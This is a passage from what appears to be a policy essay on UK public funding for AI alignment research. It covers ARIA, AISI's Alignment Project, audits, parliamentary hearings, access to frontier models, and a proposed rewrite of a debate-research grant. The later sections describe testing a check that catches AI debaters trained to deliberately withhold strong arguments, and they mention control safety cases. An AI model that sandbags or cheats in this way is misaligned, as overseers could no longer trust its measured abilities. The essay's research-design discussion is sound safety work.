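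Easy checks can be useful. ARIA wanted proofs because they are easy to check, and its cybersecurity projects test whether an attacker can break a component. But for most grants, the easy check covers only whether the team did the work, and nobody pays to find out whether the result holds up.

Repeating experiments would not have to cost much. With 5% of the Alignment Project's budget, or £1.35 million, AISI could pay for 13 repeat experiments at about £100,000 each. It could choose the results that developers were most likely to rely on. The midtraining study would be a good candidate because its team could afford to run most versions only once.

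### Audits and parliamentary inquiries

Outside scrutiny has done little to fill this gap, and no official audit seems to have assessed whether any of these programmes is making progress on alignment.

In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office signs off ARIA's accounts, and ARIA says it received a clean opinion for 2025–26. Such an audit checks whether the accounts are accurate and whether the agency spent the money as Parliament intended, but not the quality of the science.

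The audit office also does value-for-money studies, which come closer to answering that question. In late November 2026, the recent work listed on the National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page included studies of research infrastructure and of grants from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, but none on ARIA or AISI. The page shows only the latest work, so an older study could exist, but one covering the Alignment Project is unlikely because the project is so new.

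In July 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised UKRI for a lack of transparency, accountability and clear objectives, according to Lab News' *Parliament's senior committee claims UKRI lacks accountability* (2025). Similar criticism would apply to some of the safety funds. For example, AISI gave the Alignment Project a detailed research agenda but no target for the fund as a whole, so a committee would find it just as hard to judge whether the fund had succeeded.

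Committees have questioned ARIA directly at least twice. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's hearing in September 2025 covered failure, ethics, regional funding and how ARIA gets its money. Near the end, Gur brought up Safeguarded AI himself, saying that ARIA had to think through, among other things, how anyone would adopt the approach "even if it works". Less than three months later, ARIA announced that it was changing the programme.

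A House of Lords committee questioned Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher, in September 2026. Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of the organisations that help ARIA turn research into companies were American, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). He feared these partners would help foreign investors buy the best results. Fisher said the partners had to set up in Britain and invest all the money there. She also said ARIA, unlike DARPA, "still has to prove its existence".

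Clifford had resigned as ARIA's chair before that hearing, after critics said his new senior role at Anthropic created a conflict of interest. Fisher told the peers she understood the concern and that ARIA had no part in the decision. This matters for safety funding because Anthropic and ARIA both back the Alignment Project, and a public funder needs to be free to fund research that embarrasses an AI company. There is no suggestion that Clifford's move affected any grant.

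ARIA's critics have mostly focused on issues other than AI safety. The campaign group ETC Group has attacked it over its experiments in cooling the climate. MPs asked where the money went and peers asked who would profit from it, but nobody at either hearing seems to have asked what Safeguarded AI would have to show by the end of 2027.

### What a grant cannot buy

The third explanation is that researchers outside AI companies cannot reach the higher levels by themselves. Those levels depend on a developer's decisions, which a funder cannot control through a grant.

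Models are also getting harder to access. Resolution expects some of the best models to stay unavailable to the public for significant periods after companies develop them. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI companies already use such models internally before release, and that recent high-profile incidents involved models the public did not have. An outside team may therefore have to test its method on a model a generation older than the ones companies are using internally.

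A company may also refuse to share its newest model with anyone who cannot protect it from theft. Good security is expensive, which is one of Resolution's reasons for creating a single large organisation that can spread the cost over many projects. A university team with £450,000 for two years could not afford that security. In some cases the company may not be free to agree, because someone else has a say in who gets access.

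Resolution also says that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has changed how developers train frontier models. Its founders know the field well, but they were arguing for a new organisation when they made this claim.

Even control, where developers have adopted some methods, has not reached level four. Researchers have described what a safety case based on control might look like, but Bodkin and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated one. Developers have little reason to publish a complete safety case unless a regulator or customer demands it.

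This is a good explanation for why there are no results at levels three and four, but it doesn't explain why there are so few at level two. The midtraining team worked with an open model that anyone can download, and the Canadian rule checker is small enough to run on a single chip. Any well-equipped university group could do this kind of research.

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, also thinks people overestimate how much research needs a developer's help. When he left Google DeepMind for AISI, he believed most of the safety research he wanted to do would fit better inside a company. He calls that "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. He still thinks companies are the best place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the newest models. But he argues that their safety teams explore a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly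 because of groupthink, and that outsiders may find the ones that work.

Irving was about to start an independent non-profit when he wrote this, so he had a stake in the conclusion. He had also worked on safety at two AI companies, which makes his change of mind more persuasive. If he is right, a public fund should judge some projects by whether they open a strategy that companies have neglected, and accept that adoption may come years later or not at all.

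Money can remove some of the obstacles. AISI could pay for one secure facility and let all its grant holders use it, which would spread the cost as Resolution proposes. Where a government has a say in who may use a model, a government fund may get access more easily than a private one. Neither a shared facility nor easier access would make developers adopt the resulting methods, but both would let more teams test their methods on current models.

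### A paper on debate, rewritten

Much of the disagreement about deliverables is about whether a funder can ask for something more useful than a paper without asking for guaranteed success. The debate safety case gives funders a way to try asking for such a deliverable.

Its first claim is that the AI agent has become good at the debate game, which would be false if the agent deliberately held back a strong argument during training. To check for this, Buhl and colleagues propose freezing one debater, continuing to train its opponent, and watching for a sharp fall in the frozen debater's score. Developers would need to know how often this check works before relying on it.

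Suppose the invented debate team, with its £500,000, agreed to test the check. A second group would train 60 debaters, 30 to hold back a strong argument and 30 normally, and keep the list secret. The debate team would then use the check to guess which debaters had been trained to hold back.

| Term of the grant | Usual version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | A paper on debate | The share of the 30 dishonest debaters that the check catches, the share of the 30 normal ones it wrongly accuses, and all the data |
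| Claim it concerns | Not stated | The agent has become good at the debate game |
| What would count against the check | Not stated | It catches fewer than 24 of the 30, or wrongly accuses more than three |
| What the team gets paid for | Delivering the paper | Completing the test, whatever it shows |

The team could still write a paper, and probably would. The difference is that everyone would know beforehand what the paper had to report.

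#### What the funder would gain

A developer could use the answer in a safety case. If the check caught all 30 dishonest debaters, the developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of debaters like these. If it caught 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 92%, which is too wide a range to provide much support.

A bad result would be almost as valuable, because it would stop developers from trusting a check that doesn't work. The team would get the same payment either way, so it would have no financial reason to make the result look better than it was. This follows one part of Manso's advice, which is to tolerate failure. AISI could follow the other part by offering a second grant to teams whose results turned out to matter.

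The final review would also be simpler. AISI's staff could check that the team had tested all 60 debaters, that the second group had kept its list secret, and that the reported numbers matched the data, without having to decide whether the paper was important. Publishing the original terms with the result would let outsiders make the same checks.

#### What it would lose

A precise number can look more reassuring than it should, because the test uses models that people trained to hold back. A model that learned to do so by itself might hide it differently. Bowkis and colleagues warn about generalizing in this way from a small, deliberately flawed model to a more capable one. The rewritten deliverable would accurately measure how well the check works on debaters trained to hold back, but somebody would still have to judge how far the result applies to debaters that learned to do so by themselves.

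The safety case may also change while the team is working. Theorists replaced the protocol behind the 2025 version with a simpler one in about a year, so a two-year grant tied to a detail of the old protocol could produce results that are no longer needed. This particular check would probably still be useful, since a debater can hold back under any protocol.

If AISI had required every project to support one of the safety case's four claims, it might have lost some good research. The paper by Bergemann and colleagues on when tests can screen out misaligned models is one of the Alignment Project's two confirmed results, but it does not fit neatly under any of the claims, so the economists might not have applied. The requirement would also have pushed 60 independent teams towards AISI's view of the problem, because AISI's own researchers wrote the safety case.

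The greatest loss would be researchers' freedom to pursue unexpected findings. Capecchi's reviewers also had clear ideas about which questions were worth asking. If the debate team noticed in month five that its debaters were cheating in a new way, it ought to be able to drop the original test and study the cheating instead.

AISI could allow for this by using the stricter wording in only some of its grants, and by letting those teams change the claim after a six-month pilot if their sponsor agreed. The sponsor would need to know enough about debate to tell a promising unexpected result from an excuse, but several of the people at AISI who knew most about debate have left.
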